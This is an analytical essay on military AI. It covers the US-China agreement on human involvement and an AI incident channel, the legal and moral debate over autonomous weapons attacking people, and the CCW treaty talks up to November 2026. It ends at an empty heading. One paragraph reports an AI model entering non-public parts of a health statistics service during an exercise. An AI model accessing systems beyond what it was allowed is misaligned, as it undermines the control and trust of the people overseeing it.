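Presidents Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. His quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would be a major operation. A hurried human approval would also satisfy this wording. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

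Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. In it, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). They did not commit to cutting their arsenals. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller, so its agreement to a dialogue is a modest step. The dialogue could cover AI in warning systems, but the nuclear passage that Renshaw and Hunnicutt quote doesn't mention AI.

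### The American offer to exchange warnings

On 20 September 2026, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had just met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and said he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers, according to ABC News's *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, at first said only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI". The next day, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports.

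China accepted within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced on 26 September that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House published nearly the same terms, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Two days later, a Chinese spokesman said China was willing to keep talking to the US but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

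China had already agreed to a channel when Geiss spoke on 20 October. Global Issues still described it as a US proposal, which made Geiss's example of cooperation sound weaker than it was.

EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two governments had not publicly specified who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning. Bessent had said that either government should be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the November talks to cover safety checks before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary did not list those subjects.

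The same article mentions an OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If an American model broke into a Chinese military network in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan, China might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. A quick call from Washington could prevent that, but a real attacker would have good reason to make the same call. The channel would work much better if the two sides had agreed beforehand on what evidence to send, such as the model's logs, and had already used it for small incidents. EconoTimes summarises Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a technical event could still look like an attack.

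It is also unclear whether the channel would cover a false alarm like Petrov's. If warning software mistook clouds for missiles, the country that owned it might not know that it had an AI incident to report. The United States and the Soviet Union partly addressed this problem in a 1971 agreement that required each to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar list of reportable events for AI would be more useful than a promise to report "incidents", and neither country would have to reveal how its models work to write one.

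In the remarks Reuters reported after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of human involvement and other safeguards but did not say the channel was ready. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

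## Whether machines may select and kill people

Geiss asks whether people are going to let machines target and kill humans. This is more useful as a question about what law and morality should permit than as a request for a forecast, since the ICRC thinks there are few technical barriers to building such weapons.

An autonomous attack on a person can happen without anything resembling a decision. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user neither chooses nor knows exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Suppose an officer launches a drone over a valley for six hours to attack anyone carrying a rifle, and in the fifth hour it kills a shepherd who walks in with a hunting rifle. Defenders of autonomous weapons stress that the officer chose the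 valley, the hours and the profile, while opponents stress that nobody chose to kill the shepherd.

### Telling lawful targets from everyone else

The rule of distinction protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through capture, surrender or incapacitating wounds. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot reliably tell these people from lawful targets, and that the law forbids an army to use a weapon it cannot direct at lawful targets. If both claims are true, armies may not let machines attack people anywhere that protected people might be present.

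The ICRC says that the signs of surrender, injury or participation in fighting depend heavily on context and can change quickly. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, asked how injured soldiers would be spared if nobody was there to recognise that they were out of the fight. The roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that programmers have no definition of a civilian that a computer could apply. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, of 1977, defines civilians mainly by what they are not, and requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if in doubt.

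An army could easily build a weapon that reverses this presumption. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a UNIDIR collection of fictional cases, describes an armed group that has seized an oil platform. The army has biometric records of the platform's workers, so it could program a weapon to treat everyone not on file as a fighter, including a visiting engineer. The profile itself could also be biased. UNRIC quotes a UN expert group's prediction that the criteria for identifying combatants will probably include gender, age, race and ability.

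Even a machine with perfect sensors would have difficulty assessing proportionality. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military education site Grounded Curiosity, describes proportionality assessments as value judgements that humans must make.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known reply in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, and that it doesn't kill out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He did not claim that machines were already good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they are.

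Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both military lawyers, replied more narrowly in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that a weapon that cannot recognise civilians could still be lawful where there are none, such as in a remote desert or on the high seas far from shipping lanes. They added that a commander could assess proportionality before launch if the situation was unlikely to change much during the attack. But an area without civilians may still contain wounded soldiers or soldiers who want to surrender.

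Arkin's reply shows that the reliability argument cannot justify a permanent ban by itself. It doesn't show that any existing weapon is reliable enough, and public test results on how well weapons recognise surrender are hard to find. The standard for passing such a test is also disputed. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest asking whether an autonomous weapon would be at least as reliable, legally, as a non-autonomous one. That seems a fair start, but an average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Software that made half as many mistakes as soldiers might make nearly all of them with people on crutches, because it took crutches for rifles, and every copy of the weapon would make the same mistake.

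### Who answers for a wrongful death

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered, and considered whether any of three candidates could fairly be blamed.

- **The programmer** may have warned the army that the machine could make mistakes, and could not predict everything that a learning machine would do.
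- **The commander** gave a lawful order and could not control which targets the machine then chose.
- **The machine** cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

Sparrow's other premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it. He concluded that sending such a machine into battle would be wrong. Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). It argued that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a commander intended a crime, and that legal immunity would often protect the army or the manufacturer when victims sued.

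Schmitt replied in another 2013 article that a person can be responsible without controlling each shot. A commander who launches a weapon into a crowded market, knowing that it cannot recognise civilians, has committed a war crime, even though software picked the victims. Commanders may also be guilty if they did nothing when they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes.

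Geiss defended a similar view about states years before he joined UNIDIR. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Risk Management and State Responsibility*, a talk to government experts in Geneva in April 2016, he argued that the ordinary rules of state responsibility still apply as long as people decide to deploy the weapons. He thought violations would be hard to prove. Many rules of war require reasonable care, so a weapon might kill civilians through an unpredictable fault without anyone having broken a rule. Geiss suggested that states consider strict liability, under which a state pays for the harm even if nobody was at fault. States have already accepted strict liability for damage their falling satellites cause on the ground.

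Strict liability would help the family, but it wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to deserve blame. War already produces many deaths for which nobody is clearly to blame. American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, even though a person had pressed the button. Autonomy could make such cases more common by spreading the choices among engineers, testers, data suppliers and officers. UNRIC insists that every decision by these weapons be traceable to a human. An army could do that by recording who approved the profile, the area and the launch. The record would identify a person to question, but that person might still have done nothing wrong.

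The responsibility argument is therefore a better reason to change the law on liability and command than to ban the weapons. It would be stronger against a state that refused to keep records or pay compensation.

### Being killed lawfully by a machine

The dignity argument applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. Its best-known advocate was Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's expert on unlawful killings. In that role, he asked governments in 2013 to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. Heyns held that a human must deliberate about a person's life before deciding to kill them. Software can match a person to a profile, but it doesn't understand death and cannot consider whether to show mercy. A soldier it kills is therefore treated as an object, even if a human could lawfully have fired the same shot. The ICRC also says that only humans can understand the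 intrinsic value of a human life.

Heyns set out the argument at length in *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy* (2016), an academic collection that Geiss co-edited. In a reply in the same book, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that it matters to victims whether a bomb comes from a piloted aircraft or an autonomous one. Their interest is in not being wrongly killed, maimed or terrorised. Gunners who shell a wood ten kilometres away have never considered the individual lives of the people in it, and few lawyers think this alone makes artillery unlawful.

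Heyns's supporters can answer that gunners at least decide to shell a particular wood at a particular moment, and may refuse. People also sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully kill. George Orwell wrote that while fighting in the Spanish Civil War he once didn't shoot an enemy soldier because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. An autonomous weapon would have fired unless someone had anticipated such a case and programmed it not to. Nobody knows how often such mercy saves lives, or how many people soldiers kill in anger whom a machine would not have fired on.

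Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten people in a battle and machines would wrongly kill five. Birnbacher's reasoning favours the machines. Someone who fully accepts the dignity argument must prefer the soldiers and justify the five additional deaths to the victims' families. If machines would instead wrongly kill fifteen, the reliability argument is already enough to reject them, and the dignity argument only adds another reason. The dignity argument changes the verdict only where machines do at least as well as people, which is also where it looks least attractive.

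Geiss was worried about machines making life-and-death decisions long before he raised the question with journalists. In *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2015 paper for a German political foundation, he warned that machines would eventually make such decisions on the battlefield unless states restricted the technology early. He also noted that states broadly supported "meaningful human control" but had not settled what it meant. His belief that states will remain responsible for these weapons is consistent with wanting to limit them.

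### Three policies

Of the three arguments, only the one from dignity supports a permanent ban on all autonomous attacks on people. Someone who worries mainly about reliability could accept a ban that ends when the technology improves, or one that covers only unreliable weapons.

**A ban on attacking people.** The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to apply force against people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons, such as those used against tanks or incoming missiles, within strict limits. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, these limits cover duration, area, scale and situation, and include a rule against use where civilians or civilian objects are present. Article 36, a British campaign group, had argued for the same ban in its 2019 briefing note *Targeting people*, but warned that it would not be enough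 by itself.

In a position paper updated in March 2026, the ICRC (2026) points to weapons that states banned before armies used them widely, such as certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers more recently. It also notes that states first restricted anti-personnel mines and later banned them. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, though armies probably gave them up easily because they had little need of them. The mine ban is less encouraging because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty since 2025, fearing a Russian invasion. They might reject limits on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

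The ICRC (2026) regretted that a CCW conference in November failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its law blog returned to the subject on 3 December with *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), whose full title refers to an "urgent need to revisit" a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. The word "revisit" suggests that the idea had lost support in the talks.

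**What diplomats call the "two-tier approach" would ban weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest.** In 2023, Guterres recommended a version that would ban weapons that both work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with that law. *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (Global Issues, 2023) reports that he and Spoljaric also drew a moral line against machines targeting humans that year. That line goes further, because a weapon could comply with the law and still target humans.

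Armies already may not use a weapon that cannot obey the law, so the ban in this policy would add little, and most of the policy's effect would come from its limits. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that the Geneva negotiators' draft, as of March 2026, included keeping the weapons within a defined perimeter and restricting their use to "military objects". If states read that phrase literally and applied it to every attack, the policy would come close to the ICRC's ban, since a soldier is not an object. But armies could still let machines attack people if states treated the restriction as one optional safeguard among several.

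**Existing law with national review.** Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires its parties to check whether any new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't prohibit weapons that select people. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, a view close to Arkin's.

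Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It set out this position in a 2022 working paper, *Application of International Law to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which appears in UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (2023), a collection of states' submissions. Russia holds that each state should decide what form human control takes, and that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators. In 2017 it had also objected that new rules were premature because no working autonomous weapons existed, but if Ukraine is right about the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia, Russia has since used some.

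National review lets engineers and lawyers examine the actual weapon, whereas a treaty has to cover weapons that nobody has built yet. But the government that wants the weapon also judges it, usually in secret, and few states are known to have a formal procedure. Two governments could approve the same drone for opposite reasons without outsiders being able to find out.

### A drone over retreating soldiers

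UNIDIR's collection, published in June 2026, contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, most of them about a war between two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta. In its July announcement, *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), UNIDIR stressed that the scenarios come with questions but no answers. The questions cover only humanitarian law, so the scenarios can't settle the argument about dignity. They are still useful for testing the three policies, because they specify the weather, the target and who else might be there.

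In one scenario, Alpha's troops attack a 500-metre stretch of mountain trenches held by a reinforced battalion. Fog limits visibility to a few hundred metres. No civilians live nearby, but there may be a small medical post with wounded soldiers among the trenches. In another, an autonomous weapon could cut off the enemy's retreat in a high mountain pass.

Suppose Alpha combines the two. It sends loitering weapons, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it, to attack soldiers who leave the trenches. The defence collapses and 200 soldiers climb out. Of these, 120 run for the rear with their rifles, 50 raise their hands and 30 are too badly wounded to fight. The 120 are lawful targets, because retreating is not surrendering and they could be defending the next ridge by evening. It is unlawful to attack the other 80. A soldier who drops his rifle and keeps running is harder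 to classify, since he hasn't clearly offered to surrender.

Soldiers have surrendered to drones. In 1991 Iraqi troops on the island of Faylaka gave themselves up to an American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut used gestures to plead with a Ukrainian drone, whose operators then led him to their lines. Both times, people watching the video understood that the soldiers were surrendering. Alpha could program its drones to recognise a particular signal and announce it by leaflet. But Beta's soldiers might not have read the leaflet, the wounded might be unable to give the signal, and others might fake it to escape.

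The longer a drone stays in the air, the more likely it is to make a mistake. Suppose it checks each person once a second and mistakes a surrendering soldier for a fighter in one check out of a thousand. Over ten minutes it checks him 600 times. If it attacks after a single wrong result and the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks him is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. Engineers could require the drone to identify him as a fighter three times in a row before attacking, which would reduce the chance to less than one in a million if the errors were independent. But they would not be, because fog that hides a man's raised hands in one second will probably hide them in the next.

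Under the ICRC's proposal, Alpha could not send these drones after the soldiers. That would protect the 80, but Alpha might lose some of its troops to the 120 who got away. Alpha could still use drones that need an operator's approval for each attack, as long as Beta didn't jam the link. Under the two-tier approach, the answer would depend on tests. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the weapon can recognise people who are out of the fight and break off an attack if a target's status changes, and how the fog would affect this. Unless Alpha could show good results in fog, its commander should not launch. Under national review, Alpha's lawyers ought to ask the same questions, but Beta's soldiers would have to trust the lawyers' answers.

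This is a strong case for a ban, at least on current evidence, because people are likely to surrender just where and when Alpha wants to use the weapon. But the ICRC's line between people and objects would produce some odd results. If the 120 soldiers climbed into army trucks, a drone that attacked trucks might count as a weapon against objects, and they would lose the protection they had on foot.

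### A frigate and fast boats

The distinction between people and objects is even harder to draw at sea. In another of UNIDIR's scenarios, a frigate is passing through a narrow strait near a busy commercial port when its sensors detect several fast boats, some apparently on course to intercept it. An armed group is known to attack with ordinary boats, which may sometimes carry explosives. Fishing boats, merchant ships and service craft are all around. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe two ways to use an autonomous weapon here. Sailors could designate particular boats as hostile and leave the weapon to engage them, or the weapon could find, classify and attack boats by itself.

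If sailors designate the boats, people have selected the targets, and the main risk is that the weapon loses track of a designated boat in heavy traffic and hits the one beside it. If the weapon selects the boats, its target profile describes an object, but everyone involved knows people are on board.

A crew has far more time to respond to an approaching boat than to a missile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, while a boat doing 40 knots takes almost two and a half minutes. Sailors can use that time to call the boat by radio, fire a flare or look at it through a camera. When the US Navy adapted its Phalanx gun for use against small boats, it added an infrared camera so that operators could identify them. The best argument for letting the gun select targets itself is that several boats attacking at once from different directions would leave much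 less time for each.

Leaving the gun on automatic is dangerous mostly because ships meet so many harmless boats. If a navy's ships meet 10,000 small craft a year in such waters, and the software wrongly classifies one in a thousand as hostile, it will fire on ten harmless boats. A captain who switched to automatic only once an attack had clearly begun would expose far fewer harmless boats to this risk.

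Sailors make both kinds of mistake too. In October 2000 the crew of the American destroyer Cole let two men bring a small boat alongside in Aden, and the men blew up the boat, killing 17 sailors. In July 2012 a security team on an American supply ship near Dubai fired on a fishing boat it mistook for a threat, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three. Software might have done better, but the difficulty in both cases was knowing what the people in the boat intended, which a radar track doesn't show.

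The dignity argument is weaker here than in the mountains. People who drive a boat full of explosives at a ship force its crew to choose quickly between the attackers' lives and their own, so it seems odd to say that the attackers are entitled to have a human deliberate first. The fishermen nearby have a much stronger complaint, but it is about being wrongly killed, not about dignity.

The ICRC's limits rule out autonomous attacks where civilians are present, so it could forbid the automatic mode in this strait without deciding whether a crewed boat is a person or an object. It would have to decide that for a sea where no civilians were present. The two-tier approach would probably allow the gun there, but in the strait only if sailors picked which boats to attack or the software proved very reliable in traffic. The American directive exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that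 defend crewed ships, but only if they select "materiel" targets. Pentagon lawyers could argue that a boat is materiel even with a crew in it.

Whichever rule applied, the gun would have to stop firing once it had disabled a boat. Survivors in the water count as shipwrecked, and nobody may attack them unless they resume fighting. A gun that follows boats by radar may be unable to tell survivors from wreckage, so a sailor would have to watch the water and stop it.

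## The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons

No treaty settles whether a captain may leave a gun in automatic mode among fishing boats. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026 they agreed to continue drafting until 2028, without deciding whether the result will be binding. Most of them had wanted more, but failed to get it largely because of the CCW's decision-making rules.

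### How states decide in Geneva and New York

The CCW dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The newest is from 2003. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol. Much of what is known about the closed meetings in November comes from Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty, so his account may reflect that position.

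Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of its 128 parties can block a meeting's agenda as well as a treaty. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned "from an aspiration to a requirement" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Many other international bodies vote when they can't agree on procedure.

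Consensus lets every party block a text, but this power is much more useful to a government that wants no new rules. Russia gets what it wants by blocking a strong text, whereas Austria, which wants a treaty, risks letting the talks lapse without one if it blocks a weak text. Russia knows that Austria will therefore usually accept the weak text.

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, which can adopt resolutions over the objections of some states. These resolutions are not legally binding, even after the full Assembly adopts them. The Assembly can also start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

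### Twelve years of talks

Diplomats and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's short history of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW's parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts at their review conference, which they hold about every five years to decide on major new work.

Supporters of a treaty hoped for a breakthrough at the next review conference, in December 2021. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among those opposed. The conference told the experts only to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

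In 2023 the parties asked the experts for something closer to a draft treaty, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech published in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording allowed governments that wanted a treaty to regard the elements as a first draft, while their opponents could regard them as material for voluntary guidelines.

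Pressure was also growing outside the CCW. In October 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. That autumn the First Committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 164 votes in favour. It passed further resolutions with 161 votes in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026.

Support was therefore roughly flat, but the requests became firmer. In 2023 the committee asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York through what became Assembly resolution 79/62. In 2025 it asked the CCW to finish the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By 2026 it wanted the CCW to start negotiating.

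The Assembly has a separate series of resolutions on military AI in general. The first, resolution 79/239, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with the United States in favour. A year later the United States voted against the successor resolution, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation called that resolution a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global regulation.

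That second resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges among states, which took place in June 2026. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise them for the Assembly in the autumn. The exchanges could cover cases where an officer approves targets from a screen, whereas the CCW talks are about weapons that attack without such an officer. But states had no text to negotiate in the June exchanges, so the UN has done least on the part of military AI that takes up most of Geiss's warning.

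On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing a "moral red line". Their deadline and the end of Guterres's term were both four months away.

### The experts' text of September 2026

The experts agreed on their text during the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The following week, In den Bosch presented the text to a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' machine-generated transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, includes his speech.

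By his account, the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and affirms that humanitarian law applies to such systems. It requires human judgment and control to ensure that users comply with the law, and explains how people are to exercise both. It also contains measures on responsibility and on reducing risks at each stage of a weapon's life.

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The majority had conceded on the two most disputed words, and the draft included "identify" and kept "lethal", which SIPRI notes was already in the group's title and mandate.

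Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, objected that keeping the word "lethal" could leave some autonomous weapons unregulated. A government might argue, for example, that a drone built to destroy radars isn't lethal, even though soldiers operate the radars.

Acheson (2026) reported in January, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, that the draft had also lost its language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The idea of predictability partly survived, since In den Bosch said the final text requires people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

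Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Austria did not name the delegations, but Løvold names the United States and Russia. Løvold also repeats the description "death by a thousand paper cuts," which someone familiar with the talks gave to the Washington Post.

Opponents of a treaty conceded fairly little by agreeing to what remained. The experts recommended that the review conference endorse the elements, but "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and left the conference to decide the next step. Austria thought that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

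### Plans for a negotiation

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the experts negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. Their proposal contained no prohibitions of its own and would have started from the September elements. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, proposed a slower schedule. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

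Six days later the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The vote put less pressure on the Geneva talks than one might expect from the 163 votes in favour. The resolution mentions "an instrument", which need not be a treaty, so a government could support the resolution and still prefer voluntary rules. At least 39 of those votes also came from countries that had no say in Geneva because they were not parties to the CCW. The CCW has 128 parties, and four of them voted no, so at most 124 could have voted yes.

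### The review conference, 16 to 21 November

Russia held up two smaller CCW meetings the week before the review conference by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and that any state be able to stop them. Its real target was the European Union, which has used its observer status to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Both meetings ended without an agenda. On Monday 16 November, Russia also blocked the review conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

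At the conference, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. The drafting took place in a closed meeting. The sequence in the table comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| When | The wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The starting point |
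| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and the product were in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mostly restate existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A protocol became only the likely result, and soon the presumption went too |
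| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Its legal status was left open |
| About 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, and no mention of prohibitions |

The conference adopted the last version. Jurist, a legal news service run largely by law students, describes the final document as a mandate for the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They are then to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

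Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject a mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". Any of the pro-treaty governments could have blocked the mandate under the consensus rule, but none did. By then it was half past three in the morning, and the alternative was probably no mandate.

### What the word "elaborate" changes

Losing the word "negotiate" was a political defeat for the treaty's supporters, but the word matters less than the fight over it suggests, because a mandate to "elaborate" a treaty can also produce one. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later.

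That committee, however, knew it was writing a convention and could vote if it failed to agree. The autonomous weapons group has neither advantage. The other words that disappeared overnight, "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions", would have specified what kind of text the group should write and what to put in it.

The new mandate goes slightly further than earlier ones. The experts had to elaborate "possible measures" after 2021 and "elements of an instrument" after 2023, and now they have to elaborate the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an AP story. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

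Fihn's description seems closer to the truth, because many steps remain. The experts have to agree on a text, and the parties then have to agree to make it a protocol, both by consensus. Governments then have to join it one by one, and a CCW protocol takes effect only six months after the twentieth joins. The protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war each took about three years from adoption to entry into force. If this one went as smoothly, it would take effect around the end of 2031, five years after Guterres's target date for a finished treaty.

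### Who blocked what

News reports disagree about who was responsible. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist blame both the United States and Russia. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss report that singles out the United States among the opponents.

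These accounts fit together if they describe different parts of the week. Løvold reports that Russia and the United States both kept weakening the text until Thursday, and that the majority made its later concessions to win over both. But in his account of the last hours, only Russia objects to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. So Russia seems to have blocked the final compromise. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted that compromise or was content to let Russia refuse it. The meeting was closed, and Løvold's evidence for the last night comes partly from what delegates murmured in the hallways.

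In September Russia's delegate repeated that existing law was enough and said the experts' group should remain "a forum for discussions". The delegate also said that moving the subject to any other forum would be counterproductive, as one would expect from a government that can block decisions in the CCW but would be outvoted elsewhere.

**The United States** wanted voluntary norms. It had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, so its opposition in 2026 was a change. Although it sided with Russia on some issues, it objected to the Russian conditions for observers. According to Reaching Critical Will, its delegates had argued in 2025 that the experts needed, and could achieve, both quality and consensus.

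**Israel** voted against the October resolution and had insisted on the word "lethal" during the drafting. It also opposed a treaty in 2021. Reports on the conference's last night do not describe Israel as blocking anything, perhaps because opposition from Russia and the United States made that unnecessary.

**China**'s position is less clear. It welcomed the September text and told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW, through a "mutually acceptable mandate". It was not one of the five states that voted no in October, though it had also insisted on the word "lethal". In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly, for instance as weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started. Such a ban might not affect any weapon an army wants, so China could support a treaty while giving up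 very little.

India voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2023 but was not one of the five opponents in 2026. It had resisted a treaty in 2021 and later pressed for the narrower definition. The change in its vote may mean that India now finds negotiations acceptable, or only harmless as long as they stay in the CCW and require its consent.

The pro-treaty group was large but disagreed on details. The seven sponsors wanted a protocol in 2027, while most of their supporters accepted 2028. Egypt asked for a fixed deadline, and Norway for a strong mandate covering both prohibitions and regulations. The United Kingdom, an opponent in 2021, took neither side. In September it asked for a mandate that could "command broad support", which left it free to accept almost any mandate.

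### Whether the calls for a treaty were gaining ground

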